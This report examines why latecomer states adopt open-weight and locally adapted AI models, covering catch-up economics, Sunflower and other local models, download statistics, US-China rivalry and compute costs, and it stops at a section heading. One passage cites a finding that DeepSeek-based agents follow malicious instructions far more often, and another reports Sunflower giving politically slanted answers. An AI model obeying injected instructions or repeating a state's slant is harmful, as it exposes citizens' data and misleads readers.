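# Latecomer states' demand for AI: effects on proliferation and on support for safety rules

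## Latecomer states and how they catch up

Most countries build neither frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, nor the chips that run them. Their governments still want AI in schools, clinics and tax offices, so they have to get it from someone else. Algeria could have paid an American company for access to a model on that company's servers. Instead, its ministries agreed in August 2026 on a plan for public services that relies on open-source models and on computing power inside the country, according to *Algeria Approves Inter-Ministerial AI Roadmap Built on Sovereign Open-Source Models* (Whitehead, 2026).

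Users can reach a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, only through its developer's servers. They pay by use, and the developer decides how far they may customise the model and can cut them off. An open-weight model, such as the Chinese models Qwen (from Alibaba) and R1 (from DeepSeek), has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the learned parameters that turn an input into an output. American frontier companies mostly sell closed access and Chinese ones mostly publish weights, as Munga (2026) observes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*. Journalists and ministries often call open-weight models "open-source", but strictly that term applies only to models such as OLMo, whose makers also publish the code and information about the training data.

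For a small developer, the difference in cost can decide whether a product gets built. Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, adapted a Chinese model to about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance. He estimates that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost him more than $1 million. Both figures are his own, and they come from *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), a dispatch by Xinhua, China's state news agency, which has an interest in promoting Chinese AI.

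The Ugandan case, a model called Sunflower, is better corroborated. Sunflower is a local model, one that developers build or adapt for a country's own languages, data and needs, usually from an open-weight base. It gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 languages. Its developers tried tools from Meta and Google before choosing Qwen, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a Radio France Internationale story. For newer work they turned to Gemma, Google's open-weight family, because its small versions need less computing power, fit on phones and can handle speech. Munga concludes that African developers are choosing a product, not a geopolitical side. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, has likewise said that his government will align with neither Washington nor Beijing on AI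 (Whitehead, *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side*, 2026).

This demand raises two questions for the rest of the world. The first is whether it adds to proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability, such as serious help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, to more states or to non-state groups. A tax office that automates its letters is an example of ordinary adoption, but model weights that draft good letters may also write good malware, and a publisher cannot recall a copy that someone has downloaded. The answer depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. This lag is currently a matter of months.

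The other question is whether access to AI makes a state more or less willing to accept rules about it. A safety norm is a shared expectation, binding or not, about how AI must be tested, released or restricted. Buy-in means that a state signs a rule, writes it into its own practice and keeps to it. A government has little reason to do so unless joining leaves the state at least as well off as staying outside, which is called the participation condition. Negotiators therefore often link rules to technology transfer, in which those who have a technology pass equipment, designs, rights or know-how to those who do not. Where patent holders would not share on acceptable terms, some governments have used compulsory licences, which allow a patented product to be made without the holder's consent.

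A latecomer state is a country that adopts or builds a technology after others lead in it. In AI, the term covers every state without a frontier developer of its own, including both Denmark and Malawi. Even the poorer members have little in common. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, sort developing countries by what they can do and what their governments want. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have the capital to buy chips and data centres on a large scale. India has engineers, a huge home market and working digital public services, and Brazil also has a large market and a voice in the G20. Most small island states have none of these and rely on regulatory templates from UNESCO or regional bodies. In Malawi, the World Bank, with support from the Gates Foundation, started work on bringing the Chichewa language into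 AI models (Whitehead 2026, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*). Cai and Guan expect developing countries to cooperate loosely on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models and local-language data, but doubt that they will form a bloc.

### The parts of an AI capability

A country needs at least seven things before AI does much for it, and it acquires them in very different ways.

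| Part | What it is for | How a latecomer gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The calculations that train and run models | Buys them, if exporting governments permit and supply allows |
| Data centres | Housing, cooling and connecting the chips | Buys, builds or rents them, at home or abroad |
| Electricity | Running the data centres without interruption | Builds plants and grids, or imports power |
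| Weights | The finished model | Copies open ones almost for free; rents access to closed ones |
| Data | Training a model and adapting it to local use | Copies general text; collects its own languages and records at home |
| Skilled people | Adapting, testing and repairing systems | Hires some; trains most of them over years |
| Organisations that use AI | Turning a model's output into better services | Learns by doing |

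An open-weight release gives a latecomer state the model's weights but does little to supply the other inputs, although a smaller model does need fewer chips. The gap in compute, meaning chips and data centres, is large. Cai and Guan count about 260 data centres in all of Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. These figures come from a commercial directory of sites and probably understate the gap in computing power, because the largest American sites hold far more chips than a typical African one.

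The table also shows why money alone is not enough to catch up. A Gulf state can buy everything in the top three rows and still wait years for hospital managers who know which of a model's answers to distrust. Uganda had almost none of the compute, but it had Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google research scientist who could test several models on Ugandan languages and judge which were good enough.

### Why followers can grow faster, and when they do

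Catch-up is growth that comes from adopting technology that already exists elsewhere. Marx had written that less developed countries could see their own future in the industrial ones. Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that this was half true, because in several important cases backward countries had industrialised faster than the leaders and in a different way. They could borrow machines and methods that the leaders had paid to invent, but they also had to find substitutes for what they lacked. The usual example is Germany, where investment banks supplied industry with capital, while English manufacturers had built up theirs from profits. AI latecomers can also save money by borrowing. Developers in Uganda, for example, can use Qwen without having paid to train it.

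Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explained why latecomers can advance faster than leaders. When a leading country replaces a twenty-year-old machine with the best one available, it gains twenty years of progress. A follower's twenty-year-old machine was already out of date when it was installed, so the same purchase gains the follower perhaps thirty or forty years. The follower's extra gain shrinks as the gap closes, so catch-up tends to limit itself.

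His evidence covered sixteen countries from 1870 to 1979. Over the whole period, the rank correlation between a country's starting productivity and its later growth was −0.97, so the countries that began lowest grew fastest, with almost no exceptions. The pattern was less consistent over shorter spans. The correlation was −0.92 for 1950–1979 but +0.48 for 1938–1950, when war damage outweighed other influences, and it weakened to −0.13 after 1973. All sixteen countries are rich today, so the sample leaves out followers that never caught up, and the near-perfect correlation describes only countries that succeeded.

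Abramovitz argued that backwardness is seldom an accident, because whatever kept a country from using older technology will usually hamper its use of new technology too. He said such countries lack social capability, by which he meant technical competence, with years of schooling as a rough proxy, and political, commercial, industrial and financial institutions. A country has strong potential for rapid growth when it is "technologically backward but socially advanced". He conceded of social capability that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it". This is a serious problem, because a cause that nobody can measure will fit any outcome after the fact. He added that capability can grow, as new technology puts pressure on schools and firms and they adapt with experience.

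In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. As one illustration, they noted that students who had first learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Economists have since applied the term to whole countries, where it means the skills, firms and institutions that a country needs to use foreign technology.

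Cohen and Levinthal argued that firms that do their own research make better use of other people's, so a modest home-grown AI project can be worthwhile for the understanding it brings, even if its product is inferior. *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI* (Whitehead, 2026) covers a joint model-building venture by Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, which may have a reason of this sort for working together. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that a firm that fails to invest in a field early may shut itself out of it later, because it won't know enough to see what it is missing. And they doubted that an organisation could rely on a few expert gatekeepers, because the people they inform need enough background to understand them. A country with one expert like Mwebaze therefore still needs officials in its agriculture ministry who can work with him.

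### The Nelson–Phelps model

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, had by then put the central relation into an equation. They started from American farmers, among whom the better educated took up new methods sooner because they could tell promising ideas from bad ones. Let T be the level of technology a country would have if every known method came into use at once, A the level it actually uses, and h the education of its people. Then:

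growth rate of A = c(h) × (T − A)/A

The fraction on the right is the gap as a share of the follower's own level. The coefficient c(h) sets how fast the country closes that gap, and it rises with education. T grows at a constant rate g, whatever the follower does. (In the original notation g is λ and c(h) is Φ(h).)

Take a follower far behind. The fraction is large, so A grows faster than T and the gap narrows. A narrower gap slows the follower down, and this goes on until A grows at exactly g. Put g on the left-hand side and rearrange:

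T/A = 1 + g/c

The gap never closes as long as the frontier keeps moving. To express it in years, ask how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands now. If that was L years ago, then T/A equals e raised to the power gL, which gives:

L = ln(1 + g/c)/g

Suppose the frontier advances at 5 per cent a year (g = 0.05). A country with c = 0.02 settles at T/A = 3.5, which puts it at 29 per cent of the frontier level and about 25 years behind. With c = 0.05, T/A is 2, so the country is at half the frontier level and about 14 years behind. Both countries grow at 5 per cent a year in the long run, so education affects how far a country trails the frontier but not how fast it eventually grows.

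The adjustment also takes time. In the equation, a country closes the distance to its new long-run position at the rate c + g, so one that raised its c from 0.02 to 0.05 overnight would need about seven years to get half the benefit. Nelson and Phelps chose this version partly because in a simpler one better schooling would shorten the lag at once, which they found unrealistic.

A faster frontier shortens the follower's lag in years but widens its gap in level. If c stays at 0.02 and g rises tenfold to 0.5, the lag drops from 25 years to about six and a half, but T/A rises from 3.5 to 26, so the country works at less than 4 per cent of the frontier level. A country reported to be "only a few years behind" in AI could therefore be very far below the frontier. A faster frontier also raises the return on skills. A 1 per cent rise in c lifts the country's long-run level by about 0.7 per cent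 with the slow frontier and by nearly 1 per cent with the fast one.

The model leaves out two things that latecomers care about. First, it assumes that anyone with the education to use T has access to it, which fits seeds sold by catalogue better than closed AI models or export-controlled chips. In practice, c would have to measure permission as well as ability. Second, the model doesn't allow a country with c above zero, however small, to grow more slowly than the frontier forever, because the widening gap eventually pulls its growth up to the frontier's rate. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) updates the model to include individual firms and keeps this feature. Weak schools, poor management, distorted institutions, tight credit and technology that suits rich countries better than poor ones all increase a country's distance from the frontier, but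 long-run growth is the same everywhere.

*Catching Up and Falling Behind* reaches a harsher result. In its model, technology flows in from abroad while people must accumulate skills at home. Depending on its policy and starting point, an economy may either keep pace with the frontier or fall to a minimal level of technology that no longer depends on the frontier. When the economy does take off, policies that bring in foreign technology work much better than subsidies. This gives some support to latecomer governments that put access before training, though it comes from a calibrated model and not from observed cases. The disagreement matters little for India or the Emirates but a good deal for Malawi, where better AI models abroad may or may not advance local technology.

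### Arrival and use

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, followed 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after invention. Newer technologies spread faster than old ones. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head. Adoption lags varied widely. In an earlier version of the paper (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), differences between technologies explained 54 per cent of the variation and differences between countries only 18 per cent. As Japan and later the East Asian Tigers caught up, they cut their lags sharply relative to other industrial countries.

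Countries differ in when a technology arrives and in how much people use it afterwards, and an adoption lag measures only the first. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, measured the two separately for 25 technologies and 139 countries. Curves of telephone use over time, for example, have much the same shape in each country. A late start shifts a country's curve to the right, and the size of that shift gives the adoption lag. If a country never uses telephones much, allowing for its income, its curve is shifted down, which gives the intensity of use.

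| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use (Western countries = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags shrank by about 1.1 per cent in non-Western countries and 0.8 per cent in Western ones for each later year of a technology's invention, so arrival times converged. But intensity of use in non-Western countries fell relative to the West by about half a per cent for each later year of invention, and averaged 47 per cent of the Western level. Comin and Mestieri estimate that the two trends together explain three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. In the twentieth century, most of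 this effect came from the shortfall in use.

The evidence has weaknesses. Comin and Mestieri infer lags from the bend in each curve because there is no record of when each technology reached every country, and only 65 per cent of their estimates were precise and plausible enough to keep. The trend in intensity is also weak, as the telephone's place in the table suggests. A technology's date of invention accounts for about a tenth of the variation in intensity among non-Western countries. But Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries rank in much the same order across technologies, as one would expect if something like absorptive capacity carries over from one to the next.

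*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and found that developing economies were closing the gap in intensity for those invented after 1990, which are 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. 4G arrived after two years on average, and its estimated intensity in developing economies was 135 per cent of the advanced level. However, that figure counts people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so it reflects arrival more than use. For personal computers and the internet, where the data count machines and users, estimated intensity is still only roughly 50 and 44 per cent of the advanced level.

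Open weights push this pattern to an extreme. The adoption lag for a published model can be as short as the afternoon it takes to download the file, and an open-weight equivalent of a closed model may follow within months. A health ministry that downloads the model then needs chips and reliable power, patient records in a form the model can read, text in the languages patients speak, staff who can test the answers, and clinics willing to change how they work. Each of these takes months or years, while the frontier keeps moving. This delay protects much less against misuse, because a small skilled group can do harm with the weights and a rented server long before a ministry can put the model to use in its clinics.

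## Open-weight models and local models

Companies that make closed models sell access to them in most countries, so a latecomer state can use AI without downloading any weights. Governments and developers who want weights anyway cite price, language, control over data, security of supply, skills and prestige. There is good evidence for the first two, but the evidence for the rest is mostly what officials and developers have told reporters.

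In mid-2026 the Chinese company Moonshot charged about $3.40 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output from its open-weight model Kimi. Anthropic charged $25 for the same amount from Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5, according to 华侨网's *“训练速度快且成本低”，非洲开发者集体转向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of an article in *Foreign Policy*. Plenty of work does not need the strongest model. Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims, uses Chinese models for high-volume sorting and data extraction and keeps Western ones for complex or sensitive cases, allAfrica reported. Some African developers compare using an American service to renting a house and downloading a Chinese model to owning one, according to Zhang Jiaxin's *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (2026), an article in China's state-run *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on the *New York Times*.

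Language matters most as a reason to use open-weight models where commercial developers see no market. Uganda has about 40 languages, while OpenAI officially supported 59 worldwide in 2025. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Ugandan model, reports that ChatGPT mistook a question in Acholi about how to apply for a passport for one about distance. A developer who has a model's weights can train it in Acholi without waiting for OpenAI.

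Open weights also let a bank run a model on its own servers, so identity documents and customer files never leave the building. A customer who has already copied the weights can keep using the model after the supplier closes their account. Fear of losing access shows up more in government plans, such as Algeria's, than in what developers tell reporters. Open weights only partly protect against losing access, because a country cut off from new releases would keep a working model that fell further behind the frontier every month.

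The wish to build skills follows Cohen and Levinthal's reasoning about firms that do their own research. According to Njaaga's *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*, Kenyan researchers want African governments to build their own systems on Chinese open models instead of importing finished ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether such projects leave a country with more skilled people, though Sunbird AI, the Kampala non-profit that makes Sunflower, expanded from about 30 Ugandan languages in 2025 to 67 African languages a year later. Prestige is easier to see, since Uganda's Ministry of ICT calls Sunflower "a symbol of inclusion, independence, and national pride".

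### How developers make a local model

Training a large model from scratch takes thousands of advanced chips running for weeks. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) calculated that Brazil and Mexico could train a model comparable in scale to one of DeepSeek's largest by running older chips for 150 days instead of 90. No one has tested this by building the model. Latecomer states usually adapt an open-weight model instead, which costs a tiny fraction as much.

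The developer first picks a base model, weighing its licence, its size and how well it handles related languages. The developer then decides whether to change the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens from a fixed list. That list favours languages that were common in the original training text. AI Singapore, the national programme behind the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia, kept the original tokenizer when it adapted Nemotron 3, an open-weight family from the American chip company Nvidia. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that, as a result, Khmer, Lao and Tamil text took about five times as many tokens as with an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. The model can therefore process only about a fifth as much Khmer text at once, and it learns less from each page. Adding Khmer tokens would help, but it would require changing the layers that link tokens to the rest of the model, which AI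 Singapore left for later.

Next, the developer resumes training the base model, this time on local text. This step is called continued pretraining, and its computing costs are surprisingly low. The table shows the cost of four runs at an illustrative $4 an hour for one H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

| Run | Text | Chips and time | Cost at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 14B | 0.75 billion characters | 4 for about 6 hours | about $100 |
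| Sunflower 32B | 0.75 billion characters | 8 for about 8 hours | about $260 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | 150 billion tokens | 32 for 114 hours | about $14,600 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | 33.5 billion tokens | 32 for 187 hours | about $23,900 |

(The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.) These sums leave out salaries, failed runs and, above all, the collection of text. Shikoh Gitau, who heads the Kenyan consultancy Qhala, estimates that training in African languages costs 3 to 30 times as much as in English, because so little of the text is digital.

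Sunbird had to create much of its own training text. Its staff scanned out-of-print books and schoolbooks, and transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from Simba FM, a local radio station. They also used Bible translations in 28 languages, some in forms that nobody speaks now. For the languages with the least text, they trained a separate translation model and used it to translate English sentences into those languages. Even if every character in Sunflower's corpus counted as a token, the corpus for the smaller SEA-LION model would be 200 times as large.

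Continued pretraining can also make a model lose what it learned earlier. Sunbird mixed example conversations into its local text to prevent this, and AI Singapore added mathematics, code and English reasoning.

After this stage, a model can continue text but is poor at following requests, so the developer tunes it on examples of instructions and good answers. Sunbird used about 3,000 examples, mostly translations. The resulting model translated well but got stuck in loops and made things up. Sunbird then trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the good one over the bad one. In one pair, the good answer used the correct title for the king of Buganda, *Kabaka*, and the bad answer used *Mwami*.

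Testing needs people who speak the language. Sunbird used a language model to write 100 English sentences on subjects such as farming advice and doctors' visits, and professionals translated them into 31 languages, every one for which Sunbird could find a translator. Because a model generated the sentences, they may differ from the questions Ugandans actually ask. Volunteers found faults in the tested model that scores would have missed. It did not understand slang, it answered questions about fictional things as if they were real, and when someone wrote in Dopadhola it sometimes replied in Acholi, a related language that was more common in its training data.

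The last cost is hosting, which continues for as long as anyone uses the model. A small model reduces this cost a great deal. Crane AI Labs chose the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma for a Swahili model that runs on the phone itself, according to *Swahili Gemma 1B from Crane AI Labs bridges the gap*, Google DeepMind's own publicity for Gemma.

### Sunflower, from Qwen to Gemma and back

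Sunbird built the first Sunflower models, released in October 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen 3. Akera and colleagues scored translations with chrF, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the character sequences in a machine translation match those in a human one. Averaged over 31 languages and both directions, Qwen 3 32B scored 0.192 before adaptation and 0.400 after. The adapted model, Sunflower 32B, was the best translator in 24 of the 31 languages, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

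Sunflower 32B's lead in translation was narrow. It scored 0.435 against Gemini's 0.408 when translating into English, but Gemini was slightly ahead when translating out of English on BLEU, a stricter measure that counts matching words and phrases. Sunbird had trained its model for translation, and on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, it averaged 41.7 per cent, compared with 64.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

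Ernest Mwebaze, Sunbird's founder, has said that Qwen handled Ugandan languages better than American models. Published scores for the unadapted models are mixed. Qwen 3 had a higher BLEU score than Gemma 3 and made far fewer character errors, but its chrF was lower. Mwebaze also mentioned cost and ease of adaptation, which may have mattered as much.

Sunflower inherited a political slant from its base model. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked Sunflower each of its questions three times in Luganda. The answers described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics and firmly denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator, although they were balanced on Taiwan's history. They also attributed Ugandan MPs' very high salaries to hard work. That explanation probably came from something in the local training, because answers from Alibaba's own Qwen models freely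 mention that the salaries are controversial. A government that works closely with the developer of the only good model in a language could gain a good deal of influence over what its citizens read.

When Sunbird used Gemma for another project, allAfrica attributed the switch from Qwen to Qwen's pro-Beijing answers. Munga emphasizes phones, speech and running costs, and the two explanations are compatible. But Sunbird kept using Qwen, and in 2026 it published one model built on each. According to Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* and Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, the Qwen model translates better in nearly every language (0.565 against 0.474 in Luganda, for instance) but is nearly twice the size. The Gemma model accepts speech, which matters where many people cannot read, but its speech recognition gets about half of Luganda words wrong, compared with one in six for Swahili. Both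 models are weak enough in the smallest languages that Sunbird advises users to have a speaker of the language check the output.

### Three other local models

Nigeria's N-ATLaS, from the company Awarri Technologies and two government bodies, covers English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. It adapts Meta's Llama 3 8B using about 200,000 instruction examples for each of the three Nigerian languages, according to its documentation as cited in *NaijaFacts* (2026). That is a large amount of instruction data, but the number of examples does not show how well the model works.

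SEA-LION has the longest record. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes its third version, which used Llama and Gemma and supported 11 languages. The fourth used Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, according to *OpenSeal* (2026), and version 4.8 moved to Nemotron. On SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, adaptation raised the smaller 4.8 model's score from 46.1 to 51.6 and the larger one's from 49.3 to 63.4. The larger model gained more from less than a quarter as much text, so the strength of the base model and the later tuning may matter more than the quantity of local data. The adaptation text included no Filipino, so any improvement in Filipino came from other languages.

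Latam-GPT, a Latin American project led from Chile, trained Llama 3.1 70B further on 300 billion tokens of Spanish, Portuguese and English. The benefit of such training may be smaller in Latin America because general models already answer most questions about the region correctly. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) tested models on regional culture and found that OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini correctly answered 81.5 per cent of the Spanish-language questions about Latin America, against 88 per cent of those about Spain. PatagonIA, a model that specialises in Chilean Spanish, did no better than medium-sized general models.

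| Model | Base | Main gain | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower | Qwen 3, later Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 | Led general models in most Ugandan languages in 2025 | Alibaba and Google for bases; American and Canadian funders |
| N-ATLaS | Llama 3 8B | Large instruction sets in three Nigerian languages | Meta for the base |
| SEA-LION v4.8 | Nemotron 3 | 5 to 14 points on SEA-HELM | Nvidia for base and chips |
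| Latam-GPT | Llama 3.1 70B | 300 billion further tokens, many from the region | Meta for the base |

### Whose models people use

Most figures on the use of open-weight models come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that Chinese models had passed American ones in monthly and total downloads, and accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over the past year. By the summer, the site listed 151,448 derivatives of Qwen (models that others had adapted from it) and 82,506 of Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Meta's models had roughly 58,000. Developers were adding about 200 Qwen derivatives a day.

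Alibaba claims that more than 300,000 models have been derived from Qwen, twice Hugging Face's figure. Fortune (2026) also reported over 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to more than 400 models, Chinese open models accounted for about half of all use in mid-2026, up from under a quarter a year earlier, according to a *New York Times* analysis cited by Zhang.

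All of these figures overstate Chinese dominance to some degree. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, many derivatives are compressed copies, and OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices. None of the figures include people who use ChatGPT directly. They also do not show how much of the use is in latecomer states, where total use is often low. According to *Foreign Policy*, about 23 per cent of people in South Africa have tried generative AI, the highest share in Africa, while Rwanda is at 7 per cent despite its government's agreement with Anthropic. Sunflower's own models had at most a few hundred downloads each in the month or so before August 2026, according to Sunbird AI's Hugging Face page, though that excludes anyone who uses them through a hosted service.

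### Why Chinese laboratories publish weights

A company that enters a market late has trouble selling to customers who already know OpenAI, but releasing its weights for free gets its model into their products anyway. Developers then write tools for the model, find its faults and build on it, which makes the next version better and more familiar. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes this as a loop in which adoption and improvement drive each other. Alibaba, which also sells cloud computing, treated Qwen as infrastructure from the start and released it in many sizes, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* reports that Baidu and Moonshot, which had mostly kept their models closed, moved toward open release within months of DeepSeek's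 success in January 2025.

Chinese officials and state media can present open weights as help that America does not offer poorer countries, a benefit to Beijing that the companies might not have sought. *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026), a Xinhua text carried by Global Times, reports that speakers at a forum in Cairo praised open source as a way for the Global South to close its AI gap. Xi Jinping's September 2026 proposal for an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, is part of the same effort.

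American legislators see China's open-weight models as part of a plan to create dependence. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China opened a joint inquiry in April 2026 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026) and published their findings in November. They noted that China's State Council had called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and that researchers at a state academy had written of combining low-cost exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds and subsidised computing keep Chinese laboratories running despite heavy losses. The committees argue that foreign users are now starting to feel the drawbacks, since new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements and Beijing has reportedly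 considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

The committees have a case, but a phrase from academy researchers does not prove that Alibaba is following such a plan. Sunbird's experience suggests that adopting Qwen ties a developer to it only loosely, because Sunbird trained a Gemma model for much the same languages within a year of its first Qwen one. The changes in licensing are more worrying for latecomers. If Beijing stopped the release of open models, latecomers would keep those they had already downloaded but lose the newer ones that make the approach attractive.

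### The American response

Washington's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the whole American AI stack to partners, as Munga notes, but the strongest American models remained closed. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees' recommendations two months later likewise began with building an American alternative. They then called for tracking where Chinese models run, sharing information about threats, punishing Chinese firms that harvest the output of American models to copy their abilities, and agreeing rules with allies.

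Some of the security worries apply in Nairobi as much as in New York. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, a figure that CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites in its own report. A ministry that connects such an agent to its citizens' records should care about that whatever it thinks of Washington. (The danger that someone misuses the weights on purpose is a separate matter.)

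But the committees also found that American businesses use Chinese open models widely, because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive alternative at that price. That makes it hard to ask Kenyan start-ups to give up models that Californian ones depend on. Offering something better is more likely to work, and developers in Kampala and Singapore have already chosen Gemma and Nemotron without any ban on Chinese models.

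### The case against local models

General models keep improving, while a local model stays fixed to its base. In 2025 Sunflower narrowly led models that are now well out of date. Where a language has plenty of digital text, as Spanish does, a local model starts with little advantage and may have none by the time it is ready. This matters much less for Acholi or Lugbara, because the text a general model would need to learn them was in printed books and radio archives until somebody collected it.

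Critics also object to the expense, which is fair when a government wants a national model mainly for the publicity of launching it. A country with few engineers might do more good by having them work on clinic records and paying for a foreign model. Sunflower's computing bill would not have paid for much of that work, though, and the data, which was the expensive part, can outlast the model. Sunbird publishes its translated sentences for anyone to use, and it could train a newer base model on them when Qwen 3 becomes outdated. If Google uses that data to make Gemini fluent in Luganda, Sunflower may become redundant, but Luganda speakers will still have gained. Spending on text, recordings and tests is therefore less risky than spending on a model from scratch.

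The third objection is that open weights only shift dependence from one supplier to another. A bank that leaves an American AI company to run its own model may end up relying on a foreign cloud provider instead. Essam Sharaf, a former prime minister of Egypt, warned at the Cairo forum that AI could deepen the Global South's reliance on outsiders for software, data, computing power and knowledge. Having several suppliers helps. SEA-LION has used base models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia, so none of them could have stopped the project by withdrawing. But it has still needed at least one of them to keep giving good models away.

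## Access to chips and computing power

Anyone can download Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, but few organisations in latecomer states could run it. A computer has to hold all of a model's weights in fast memory to answer even one question. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the documentation that accompanies the model, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores each of them in 4 bits, or half a byte:

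2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

The H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3's 1,400 gigabytes of weights alone need 18 chips. K3's layers contain 896 blocks called experts, but each token passes through only 16 of them, so it uses about 104 billion parameters, under 4 per cent of the total. This saves calculation but little memory, because the next token may need different experts.

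A real service also needs memory for each user's conversation and enough chips to answer many people at once. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026), an article by a Chinese technology writer, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. It puts their price at about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and their power draw at nearly 45 kilowatts. Adapting the model takes even more chips. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* calculates that at 16 bits per parameter, the usual precision for training, one copy of the weights occupies 5.56 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about 70 such chips. Training needs several times that much memory for its intermediate results.

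The alternative is to pay Moonshot $15 per million tokens of output, about a third of what closed models of similar ability cost, according to 快刀青衣. At that price, $2.4 million buys 160 billion tokens. For its own chips to pay off within four years, a ministry would have to generate about 110 million tokens a day, or 55,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, even before counting electricity and salaries. A large country's tax service might reach that volume, but a hospital would not.

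Small models are a different matter.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights at 4 bits | Least hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili Gemma | 1 billion | 0.5 GB | A phone |
| Sunflower, smaller version | 14 billion | 7 GB | One consumer graphics card |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 32 billion | 16 GB | One data-centre chip, with room to spare |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 data-centre chips; 64 or more recommended |

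Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters. A model that fits on one chip can therefore do a good deal of useful work, but not the long programming and research tasks on which K3 comes close to the best closed models.

Open weights still help customers who own no chips, because they can choose who runs the model. Fireworks, Together AI, Nebius and other foreign hosting companies had Moonshot's Kimi K3 ready on the day of its release, according to 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*. A Kenyan firm that distrusts Moonshot, or loses its account there, can rent the same model elsewhere, whereas with a closed model it would usually have to switch to a different one.

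### Where the chips are

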